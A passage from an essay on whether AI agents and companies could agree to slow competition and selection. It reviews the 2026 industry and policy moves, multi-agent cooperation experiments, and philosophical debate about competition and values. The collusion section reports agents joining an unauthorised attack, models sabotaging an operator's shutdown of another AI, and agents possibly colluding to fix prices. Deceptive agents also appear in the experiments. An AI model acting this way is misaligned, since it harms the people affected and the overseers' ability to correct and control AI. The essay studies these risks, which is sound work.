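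Anthropic did hold back on its own later in the year. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company wanted better security and alignment first, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

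*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A company three months ahead would lose about half its lead by stopping for six weeks, if its rivals carried on and the smaller experiments made up none of the lost time.

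Outsiders can't check how long the delay was. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. But the company had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A false statement to investors would have carried legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the pause.

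Anthropic may have given up more when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote that the delay had probably lost the company a large part of its lead of several months. A company can evidently accept some loss without a promise from its rivals, but these examples don't show that it would keep doing so after a rival overtook it. The policy change in February suggests that Anthropic wanted to avoid having to accept further losses once it was behind.

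### Why companies and states did not slow down together

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the letter, industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the American government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. Senior people at these companies could foresee the risks, and they knew that competition would make it hard for their own employers to stop.

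Amodei's September essay proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check that it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

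Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they developed. Withholding a model from the public may prevent some harm, but the company can still use it to build the model's successor.

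The second step drew a lawsuit under competition law within a week. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They claimed that Amodei's essay and his rivals' public replies amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down. Huamani reports that they did not object to a company slowing down by itself.

Lawyers draw a similar line, according to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety testing lawful but thinks an agreement to slow innovation would be hard to defend, because competition law is largely meant to stop rivals agreeing to produce less. Companies are therefore freer to slow down alone, and accept the disadvantage, than to agree that they will all slow down. Amodei had asked the government for a limited exception to allow talks about safety.

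Instead, the White House offered a voluntary accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document asking each company for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. None of these limits how fast a company may go. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may still have some effect, since the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

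Governments showed even less interest in slowing down. President Trump answered Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. In November, Trump told a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen that he would not allow any global regulation that restrained AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

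The two governments did agree on narrower matters. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported one such agreement in September. But a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed that humans should take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the American treasury secretary said this would not affect the two countries' competition for supremacy in AI. The United States had tightened its limits on chips for China that same week. Each side could accept these terms and still compete with the other in AI, which it could not do under an agreement to suspend selection.

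This evidence is about companies and states. AI agents might be able to read one another's code, which would reduce the need for evaluators, and agents outside human control would have no reason to worry about competition law. But there might also be far more agents than leading companies, and they might have less in common. Agents that worked for competing companies could still face competition law, because a court might treat an agreement between the agents as one between the companies.

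### Waiting between generations

The November proposals would slow the succession of AI generations. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research would be exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

A 14-day wait would by itself allow up to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. If agents need 30 generations of improvement before they can make binding agreements, the shorter wait spreads those generations over at least 14 months and the longer one over more than seven years. Selection has the same number of chances to act in both cases. The wait protects values only if developers use it to examine each new model and discard those with values they don't want.

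If a common rule made every developer wait 90 days, a careful developer could use that time for such checks without falling behind its competitors. A company that waited voluntarily while its competitors did not could fall behind.

OpenAI's leaders proposed a different limit, on how much more intelligent than humans AI systems may become. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes a scheme that would require companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. This could help people stay able to judge the systems they select. But Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, and an American law would not bind developers in China.

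Smaller models raise a further problem. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. He said it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. AI safety advocates also worry about those models, because people can download some of them and remove most of the safeguards. Exempting small models would spare their makers the expense, but people could go on copying and altering them with nobody checking the results.

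## What experiments with AI agents show

Nobody has yet tested an agreement to suspend selection among AI agents that control their own copying. Researchers have instead put language models into small games called social dilemmas, in which each player gains by doing something that harms the group. These games test parts of the argument, such as whether agents foresee a collapse, agree on a rule to prevent it and enforce that rule. In some of them, successful players pass on their strategies, which adds a simple form of selection.

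### Two early experiments

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues gave five agents a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately chose how much to catch, then saw one another's catches and could discuss them. The remaining fish then doubled, up to a maximum of 100 tons, so the group could take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock fell below 5 tons, fishing ended for good. Two other versions used the same arithmetic for sheep grazing a pasture and factories polluting a river.

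Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, running each one five times in each version of the simulation. Most models ruined the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Many agents failed to predict the effects of their catches. When a model chose a catch alone, it picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. The models that best predicted what the others would take also kept the resource going longest. Conversation helped too, and most of it was negotiation over limits.

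The researchers then gave the agents a version of an old moral test, in which you consider what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, a safe limit the researchers had calculated. On average, the resource lasted four months longer. The agents were evidently willing to act on a forecast, but the researchers had made it for them.

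Vallinder and Hughes (2024) added selection in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and took turns as donors over 12 rounds. A donor could give up any part of its holdings, and its partner received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so a partner could not give anything back to its donor directly. But donors could see how generous their partner had last been to someone else, and a little of what had happened before that. After each game, the richer half stayed on, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations, five times for each of three models.

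Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reliably grew more cooperative on average, and they did so in just three of their five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources at a time. In the other two, it gave away 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold will end in mutual defection, though five runs are too few to establish that such a threshold exists. GPT-4o agents became less generous in all five of their runs. None of these agents could talk, so they could not agree on anything, and any generosity that spread did so through selection.

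### Which attitudes selection favours

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, rather than choose one move at a time. They asked for strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude and turned them into code. Twelve players then met in a tournament of 1,000-round matches. After each tournament, the program copied one player, favoring high scorers. The copy replaced a player picked at random. This continued until all 12 players had the same attitude. They repeated the process 100 times for each combination of model, prompt style and starting population.

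*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) ran the same test 500 times per setting with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the share of runs that ended with only aggressive players. Each range covers all the models and prompts in a study. In the settings with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite.

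| Aggressive players at the start | Expected by luck alone | Two models, 2025 | Four models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12, no errors | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| 4 of 12, with errors | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12, no errors | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12, with errors | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggression was a disadvantage even when aggressive players began as the majority. Cooperative players earned nearly 3 points a round from one another in most settings, while aggressive ones often got stuck in mutual defection. Errors removed much of this disadvantage. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because players can no longer tell an attempt to cheat from an accident. A restraint agreement would have the same weakness if its inspectors often confused cheating with accidents.

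Aggressive strategies also did better after a model had criticised and rewritten its own strategies. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive players' average payoff rose from 61% to 91% of what cooperative players earned, and they took over in 23% of the evenly mixed populations, up from 2%. The revision evidently helped the model write strategies that exploited others without provoking endless retaliation.

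These matches all had two players. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested larger groups and got much worse results. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user told its assistant to put either itself or the group first. The assistants played three games, and users tended to copy the model and instruction of those who had earned more. The researchers ran each combination of game and group size 100 times, with 2,000 generations per run. In the table, welfare is 0% for the worst possible total and 100% for the best.

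| Game | Group-minded assistants, groups of 4 | Group-minded assistants, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

This experiment comes closer than the others to selection on values, because the instruction that spreads tells an agent whose welfare to pursue. Part of the explanation is that the shared fund doubles each contribution and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back half of what it contributed in a group of 4 but about 3% in a group of 64.

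Willis and colleagues also point to competition between groups. If half of all assistants put the group first, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such assistants, and its success gives other users a reason to copy those assistants. A group of 64 will almost never have that composition. An agreement that covered every AI agent would have no rival groups, so competition between groups could not keep its members cooperative.

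GPT-5.4 Mini was tested in both 2026 studies. In the two-player games it produced the most cooperative result of any model, with up to 70% of runs ending in all-cooperative populations. In groups of 64, its selfish assistants made up 65% of the population in the shared-fund game and 80% in the disaster game. The studies also used different prompts and selection rules, but the contrast suggests that a model's cooperation in pairs is a poor predictor of its behavior in large groups. In a pair, a player can withhold cooperation from an opponent that cheated. In the larger games, players saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not retaliate against a cheat without hurting everyone else. Willis and colleagues left out communication and reputation, which might have changed the outcome.

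Another possible remedy is to let agents read each other's code, which the theory of program equilibrium predicts can support cooperation between two strangers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this with agents that all ran the model Kimi-K2. They told some agents to maximise their own score, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive whenever it helped them. Pairs of agents wrote programs that could read each other, then revised them over ten rounds, with ten runs per pairing. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents.

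Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to calculate which kinds of agent would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceivers were each stable. In a second game, where players moved around a grid and lost points when a rival took their coins, the plain score-maximisers displaced all the others. The study only partly tested cooperation through open code, because the programs read one another's code mainly in the first round and later relied on the opponent's past behaviour.

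### Agents that write their own laws

Agents that cannot bind one another can exhaust a resource they all need. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents play households with spare electricity by day and a shortage at night. Each has to maintain its own supply, but they overdraw a shared reserve and so fail to do this.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents pass binding laws. Five agents shared a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish a round to survive. They could discuss a problem, write a law as a short computer program and put it to a majority vote. Before the vote, a checker ran the law on a copy of the game and showed the voters what it would do. Laws that passed took effect automatically in every round. Rehm ran each setting 40 times, five times with each of eight models from four companies,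 including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. A run succeeded if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Expelling a member did not count as starving it.

When the lake could supply more than enough fish, groups with laws succeeded in 75% of runs and groups without them in 52.5%. This difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons, so it could be due to chance. When the lake could supply just enough on average, both kinds of group succeeded in 5% of runs. In the harshest setting, where the lake's yield eventually fell to 28 units, below the 35 needed, groups with laws succeeded once in 40 runs and groups without them never did.

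A yield of 28 units feeds four agents, so expelling one early enough could have saved the others. Across all three settings, bills to expel a named agent made up 17% of the 2,171 proposals, but only 1.6% of those bills passed, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches. Agents were also more willing to apply a harsh rule to others than to themselves. When Qwen 3.5 122B wrote an expulsion bill, it voted for the bill 85% of the time if the preview named another agent and 3% of the time if the preview named Qwen itself.

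Rehm reran the vote on one law using different versions of it. When the law would expel someone immediately and the preview named them, 8% of votes were in favour. When it would expel someone only in a future crisis, 55% were. So agents may find it easier to accept severe terms before anyone knows whom they will affect, which is a reason to settle the penalties in a restraint agreement early. Some agents may also have voted for terms without taking their effects seriously.

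The agents could also succeed without sacrifice. In another version, Rehm gave the group a treasury of 100 units, which the agents could pass a law to share out. Success in the harshest setting rose to 27.5%, and in ten of the eleven successful runs all five agents survived. The agents agreed on restraint more easily when the group could compensate those who stood to lose by it.

These results are better evidence about whether agents can reach an agreement than about whether they can enforce one. The game enforced every law automatically, so agents could not catch more than the law allowed or fish somewhere else.

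### Learned habits and reasoned restraint

An agent might cooperate because it learned from human writing that cooperation is good, or because it worked out what would happen if it didn't. A learned habit lasts only while training keeps producing it, but later generations that have lost the habit can rediscover the case for restraint if they understand the consequences.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, they each received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common pool, which grew by 60% before its members shared it equally. If every agent contributed all its tokens, each would earn 12 more than if none contributed. Before contributing, each agent joined either a group whose members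 could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions.

Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people did in a similar earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and contributed 5 or fewer in 69% of its decisions. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, contributed about 11 tokens at its medium setting and never free-rode. Most models had five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at its highest setting had only one each. All of these models are now old, so the results are better evidence that reasoning can undermine cooperation than that it usually does.

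Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons the agents gave. Agents in groups that grew more cooperative appealed to the common good far more often than agents in groups where cooperation collapsed. Agents in the collapsing groups were more likely to cite the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which nobody can gain by changing course alone. The ordinary models may have cooperated out of habit, but o1-mini's defection doesn't show that it worked out the consequences. Textbooks on such games include the argument for free-riding, so o1-mini may have learned it from human writing too. Its reasoning was also incomplete. Contributing nothing is the best choice for one agent in a group without sanctions, but o1-mini could have joined the other group, where agents could use sanctions to make cooperation the better choice.

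Rehm's agents had that kind of option, and extended reasoning raised their success rate in the harshest setting from 2.5% of runs to 27.5%. The agents proposed more expulsions and passed a larger share of them, and every success involved removing at least one member. The two experiments are only loosely comparable because they used different models and games. Still, the results fit game theory, which predicts that an agent that thinks carefully has a reason to free-ride when nothing binds the others and a reason to vote for a rule that binds everyone.

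One way to tell habit from reasoning is to change the consequences and the wording separately. An agent that reasons from consequences should respond to the first and mostly ignore the second. Several results look more like habit:

- Vallinder and Hughes changed the value of a gift from double to 1.5 or 3 times what the donor gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still grew more cooperative and GPT-4o less so.
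- Willis and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma as a trade negotiation in some prompts. The models still recognised it and wrote strategies familiar from game theory.
- Rehm asked agents to vote on their own removal and added a one-sentence note to the ballot. With the law unchanged, approval ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on the note.

The fishery experiment is the best evidence on the other side, because models that could predict the effects of overfishing did much better at avoiding it. But this is a correlation across models, and the models that predicted well were probably more capable in other ways. Agents that cooperate mainly from habit could do so for years and still abandon an agreement when someone describes it differently.

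### Punishment and newcomers

Agents built on different models used punishment differently when they had to carry it out themselves. In one version of their game, Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend resources to destroy twice as much of a partner's. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer than without the option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents punished in fewer than one encounter in a thousand and ended up richer on average than without it. The threat of punishment may have been enough to encourage cooperation, just as honeybee workers rarely lay eggs when policing is effective, but Claude's results varied so much between runs that luck could also explain the difference.

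In tests by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, AI agents rewarded each other more often than they punished each other. People in the earlier human experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. No model gave more than 0.88, and GPT-4o gave none. But GPT-4o's groups had no free riders, so they had little need to punish anyone. It remains unknown whether such agents would punish a determined cheat.

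Only Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to a group that had already begun to cooperate. Four GPT-4o agents ran a fishery, a pasture or a river for three months before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The resource then survived in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 of 15 when all five agents had started together. That difference could be due to chance, but the total harvest also fell by almost half and was shared much less equally. In one run the newcomer took a huge catch at first, and the others persuaded it to take less. Persuasion might fail with an agent that wants growth for its own sake, and an agent that could copy itself would not have to stay in the discussion.

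The table shows what each experiment allowed.

| Study | Joint rules | Punishment | Late-arriving defector | Successful strategies spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | By talking | Criticism only | Yes | No |
| Vallinder and Hughes | None | In one version | No | Yes |
| Willis and colleagues, 2025; Zúñiga Bolívar | None | Defecting in return | No | Yes |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Choice of group | Fines and rewards | No | No |
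| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | None | Defecting in return | No | Calculated from scores |
| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | None | Defecting against the whole group | Occasional random changes | Yes |
| Rehm | Binding votes | Penalties and expulsion | No | No |

No experiment combined selection with rules that agents had made together, so it is still unknown whether an agreement among AI agents would hold if members that ignored it could multiply. A researcher could test this by letting Rehm's agents copy themselves in proportion to their catch, then adding one that could fish outside the law. None of these studies included the strongest models of 2026, which may foresee more and cheat more skilfully than the models that took part.

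### Collusion

AI agents can also coordinate for ends that people reject, and this can harm people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 AI agents in a July test had joined an attack that nobody had authorised. This isn't evidence that AI agents could limit competition among themselves.

Vallinder and Hughes end their paper with the worry that agents working for different firms might collude to manipulate prices. Price fixing is also an agreement to restrain competition, at customers' expense. Like an agreement to suspend selection, it requires its members to detect cheating and make it unprofitable, so training agents to cooperate better in general would make them better at both.

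Agents may even protect one another without an explicit agreement. Rehm cites research in which models sabotaged an operator's attempt to shut down another AI, although they had nothing material at stake. Developers have good reason to train this tendency out, but agents taught to refuse any arrangement with other AIs could not join an agreement to restrain competition either. Vallinder and Hughes leave open how to build agents that cooperate when it benefits people and refuse when it doesn't. Requiring agents to make their agreements in a form that people can read and veto would help to separate cooperation that benefits people from cooperation that doesn't, as long as people kept the power to use that veto.

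## Whether ending competition would be good

A restraint agreement could work as its members intended and still be a mistake. Competition shaped the values that the agreement would protect, and whoever enforced it would hold powers they could abuse. The case for such an agreement depends on how bad open competition would be, how badly control could go wrong and who would benefit.

### The two futures Bostrom fears

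Evolution has produced more and more complex life, but Bostrom argues that it may not keep producing things worth having. He calls the belief that it will, based on its past record, the "Panglossian view." He says that record may be partly luck. If life on 99.9% of planets died out before observers evolved, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long run of progress. Even if progress has been almost inevitable so far, it may not continue.

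In his first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", brain emulations copy themselves and compete for work. Engineers learn to split minds into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An emulation then finds it cheaper to buy arithmetic from a specialist firm than to do its own, and later it outsources language and even decisions about its personal life. Emulations that keep these abilities are less efficient, and rivals gradually displace them. Eventually the economy may consist of modules and huge assemblies of modules, none of them conscious, so it could be immensely rich without anyone to enjoy the wealth.

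Bostrom would not mind if conscious machines replaced biological humans. He also doesn't claim that minds like ours are likely to be outcompeted, since mental modules might work well only with others made to fit them.

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers are still conscious but spend all their time on drudgery. Humans enjoy games, friendship and music because the tendencies behind them once helped our ancestors reproduce. These tendencies may not help in future, and human behaviour already departs from what selection would favour. For example, few men donate to sperm banks as often as they can, although doing so would give them more children.

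In both scenarios, eudaemonic agents lose ground to fitness-maximising ones, which put everything into spreading. Fitness-maximising agents grow faster because they devote no resources to art, whether or not they are hostile to it.

Enjoyable activities might still survive competition if they advertise an agent's qualities. A peacock's tail is a burden, but it shows peahens that he is healthy enough to carry it, and human wit may have a similar use. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve many enjoyable activities. Many such displays attract mates, which emulations don't need in order to copy themselves, and an auditor could certify an agent's abilities using fewer resources than a display such as writing poetry. Displays can also be worthless in themselves. For example, chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed for prestige by destroying their own wealth in public.

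### Competition as a source of values

Millidge doubts that Malthusian competition would eliminate everything except growth. Plankton remain enormously varied despite intense competition, partly because an organism with limited energy can't be the best at everything. But variety isn't the same as value, and Millidge doesn't suppose that plankton have values.

Millidge draws his main evidence from humans. Malthusian competition made them love their friends, because friends help one another in trouble. It made them playful and curious, which leads them to explore. It also gave them anger and envy, which make them punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies built on these drives with ideas such as honour and charity, and later with liberal institutions that let people of different beliefs work together. Millidge thinks that competing AIs might develop something similar.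 He expects much less from slack, meaning freedom from competitive pressure, because most random changes to a well-adapted design make it worse. A restraint agreement would create slack deliberately, so its members would need foresight to correct such changes.

Millidge also says that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. AI populations would probably meet some of them better than humans do and others worse.

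| Condition | Why it matters | Would AI populations meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | An agent stronger than all the others combined needs no allies | Uncertain, because rapid copying could turn a small lead into a large one |
| Gains from trade | Agents with completely opposed aims have nothing to offer each other | Partly, though agents with a single goal would find fewer bargains than humans do |
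| Memory and reputation | A cheat loses future partners | Probably, if agents can't change their identities |
| Communication | Agents have to negotiate and coordinate | Probably, since they might exchange internal states directly |
| Limited computation | Agents that can't work out every case rely on rules such as "do not steal" | Less and less as they become more capable |

The last condition may matter most. A person who can't calculate when theft would benefit them is better off feeling that stealing is wrong. An AI that could calculate this might steal just as rarely, but it wouldn't need to care about honesty. If agents could also read one another's minds or merge, they would have little need for trust or loyalty. They might cooperate better than humans ever have while losing the values that humans developed through cooperation.

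Readers raised a related objection in comments on the *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. One distinguished caring about a friend from finding friendly behaviour useful, and argued that people quickly drop habits that are merely useful. This reader had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, but switched after a little thought when somebody suggested a better one. An AI that was friendly only because friendliness was useful would drop its friends as easily. Another reader said that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead.

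A participant in the same discussion replied that competition can produce goodness, as it did with humans, but conceded that it doesn't do so reliably. This one success is weak evidence of how often competition produces goodness, because only creatures that ended up with values could credit competition for them. Bostrom distrusts the record of progress for the same reason.

### Hanson's case for letting values change

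Hanson accepts much of what Bostrom fears but still prefers competition. In *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that our descendants, biological or artificial, will eventually know that they simply want more descendants. So far, evolution has given creatures a jumble of desires that led to offspring in the environments where they evolved. An agent that wanted descendants directly could better work out how to get them in varied and changing environments. Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

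A government that controlled reproduction would not necessarily prevent this. Hanson expects that selection would then favour whoever was best at influencing the government. The same could happen under a restraint agreement if officials could grant exemptions, because agents that wanted to expand would work hardest to get them. Equal quotas that nobody could adjust would give agents less to lobby for.

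Hanson thinks the only way to avoid his prediction is to stop evolution, and that doing so is not worth the risk of a slowly decaying civilisation. He is also fairly content with what competition has done so far. Animals with brains have competed for at least half a billion years, and he judges that their lives, and those of the hundred billion or so humans, have been worth living on average.

Hanson doesn't regard every change of values as a loss. If our descendants gave up speech for text, they might lose interest in music but enjoy other arts. He wouldn't risk everything to prevent that. Anyone who wants to preserve human values has to decide how specific those values are. Few people would insist on today's taste in clothes, but keeping only a value as general as wanting descendants would preserve almost nothing.

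Hanson (2025) applies this reasoning to AI in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that training an AI doesn't let anyone predict what it will want once it is powerful, and that a happy mind is unlikely to arise without careful design. Hanson objects that anyone who accepts this would have to condemn any descendants changed by selection or culture, including biological ones. He suspects that joy is common and thinks people might have a long time to reward some kinds of AI behaviour and discourage others. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argued that artificial descendants should be free to adapt and to choose what they become.

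Competition could take away that freedom, though, by shifting the population towards growth whatever most of its early members chose.

The historical record is also less reassuring than Hanson suggests. A cod can lay millions of eggs, and in a stable population only about two of them grow up to breed. Whether the other lives are worth living depends on what young fish feel, which nobody knows. No animal could outsource parts of its mind to specialists, so past competition doesn't show what happens when an agent can save money by getting rid of whatever makes it conscious.

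### What growth-maximising agents might keep

Carlsmith has asked what a world dominated by growth-maximising agents would contain, and he came to regret calling them "locusts" because the name presupposes an answer. Such agents would have to build spaceships and solve new problems faster than their rivals, so their world would be full of intelligence and discovery. It might also contain consciousness, if any agent that models itself and its surroundings is conscious to some degree.

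He is less hopeful about other things that people value. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, but that is a guess. Evolution made the gazelle beautiful while shaping it to run, but missiles are also shaped for performance and aren't especially beautiful. Agents might treat one another well when doing so benefited them, but that would not help the weak. The world might at least be varied and always changing, like an ecosystem. Carlsmith compares such a world to nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling.

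Even so, Carlsmith thinks nobody should simply let unlimited competition happen, because it could plausibly be terrible. Power and goodness are different things, and strong selection for one tends to erode the other, even if the two used to go together. Similarly, a school that judges teachers by test scores may find that scores keep rising after pupils have stopped learning more.

### What control could cost

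Carlsmith also worries that people who call for control tend to imagine their favourite version, but might get a totalitarian or incompetent one. Even a milder version could act like a guild or a monopoly, protecting its members by keeping out anyone with a better idea.

Carlsmith uses the term "deep atheism" for a basic mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. Someone who believes neither will produce good outcomes unaided may want extreme control over the universe. Carlsmith observes that in Yudkowsky's account of AI risk, humans and AIs both have this ambition. People who fear an AI will impose its values on everything may therefore be tempted to impose their own first.

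Bostrom warns that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation, whereas a bad state can ruin a country. A singleton could also become a permanent tyranny, and trying to create one by force could start a war. He adds that a singleton could contain agents with very different aims, as a liberal democracy does, and could allow experiments because it could intervene if one turned out badly.

But it would judge those experiments by its own values, which might be wrong. If an agreement had permanently fixed the values of the leading European powers in 1700, it would have preserved the slave trade. Suspending selection doesn't require fixing values, however. An agreement could end competition over numbers and resources while leaving its members free to criticise and amend its aims. That freedom would make mistakes easier to correct, but would also give persuasive bad ideas a chance to take over.

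The size of the gamble depends on what one expects from competition. Suppose a well-run controlled future is worth 100, a tyranny is worth −50, and a future of open competition is worth c. If control has a probability p of turning out well, it is the better choice when

p > (c + 50) / 150

Someone who values the competitive future at 70 should want control only if it has more than an 80% chance of turning out well, while a chance of about 37% should be enough for someone who values that future at 5. Hanson has said he might gamble on a single ruling AI if he were quite sure every alternative was worth almost nothing. He thinks the real situation is nowhere near that bad, which explains most of his disagreement with people who want to end competition.

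### Whose values an agreement would protect

An agreement protects the parties to it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, partly to avoid fighting one another, and they invited no African ruler. AIs could likewise suspend selection among themselves and divide up what humans own.

Humans could fare very differently depending on whether the agreement covered them. Suppose humans hold 2% of all resources when the AIs sign. If the agreement guaranteed that share and total resources later grew a hundredfold, humans would have twice as much as the whole world had at the signing. Without a guarantee, their share would probably shrink as other agents grew faster, even if nobody took anything from them.

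In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that a single AI that suddenly conquered everything would be less likely than a world of AIs to respect the property of obsolete humans. This is a reason to worry about merged agents and singletons, and also about a very successful agreement, because many AIs that coordinate perfectly could treat outsiders just as a single conqueror would.

Millidge suggests making as many AIs as possible care about humans, even if they differ about much else. Agents with overlapping values could then unite against the few that didn't share them, and human welfare might be one of the easiest things for them to agree on. He also hopes that brain implants will let humans take part in AI society directly. One reader of his talk thought humans would be dead before this cooperation developed, because humans are willing to cooperate even when it doesn't benefit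 them, so selfish, fast-copying agents could easily exploit them.

An agreement might also fail to protect any conscious beings, which is what Bostrom cares about. Carlsmith points out that two unconscious agents, one that wanted staples and one that wanted paperclips, could both gain from trade. They could also agree to restrain competition, and both would get what they wanted in a world where no one experienced anything.

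### Limits on growth-maximising agents alone

Bostrom doesn't think protecting eudaemonic agents requires a general end to competition, because many fitness-maximising agents are harmless and some would be useful. Suppose eudaemonic agents hold 50 of the world's 100 units of resources. If unconscious robots raised the total to 1,000 and kept 800, the eudaemonic agents' share would fall to 20%, but their holdings would rise to 200 units. Bostrom would restrict only agents that threatened to reduce what eudaemonic agents could have. He also prefers taxing outsourcing to banning it, because outsourcing may be the best way to do many tasks.

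Carlsmith's minimum is narrower still and applies to growth-maximising agents. Patience and bargaining work least well against such rivals, so banning these agents would deal with the hardest case while leaving everyone else free to compete.

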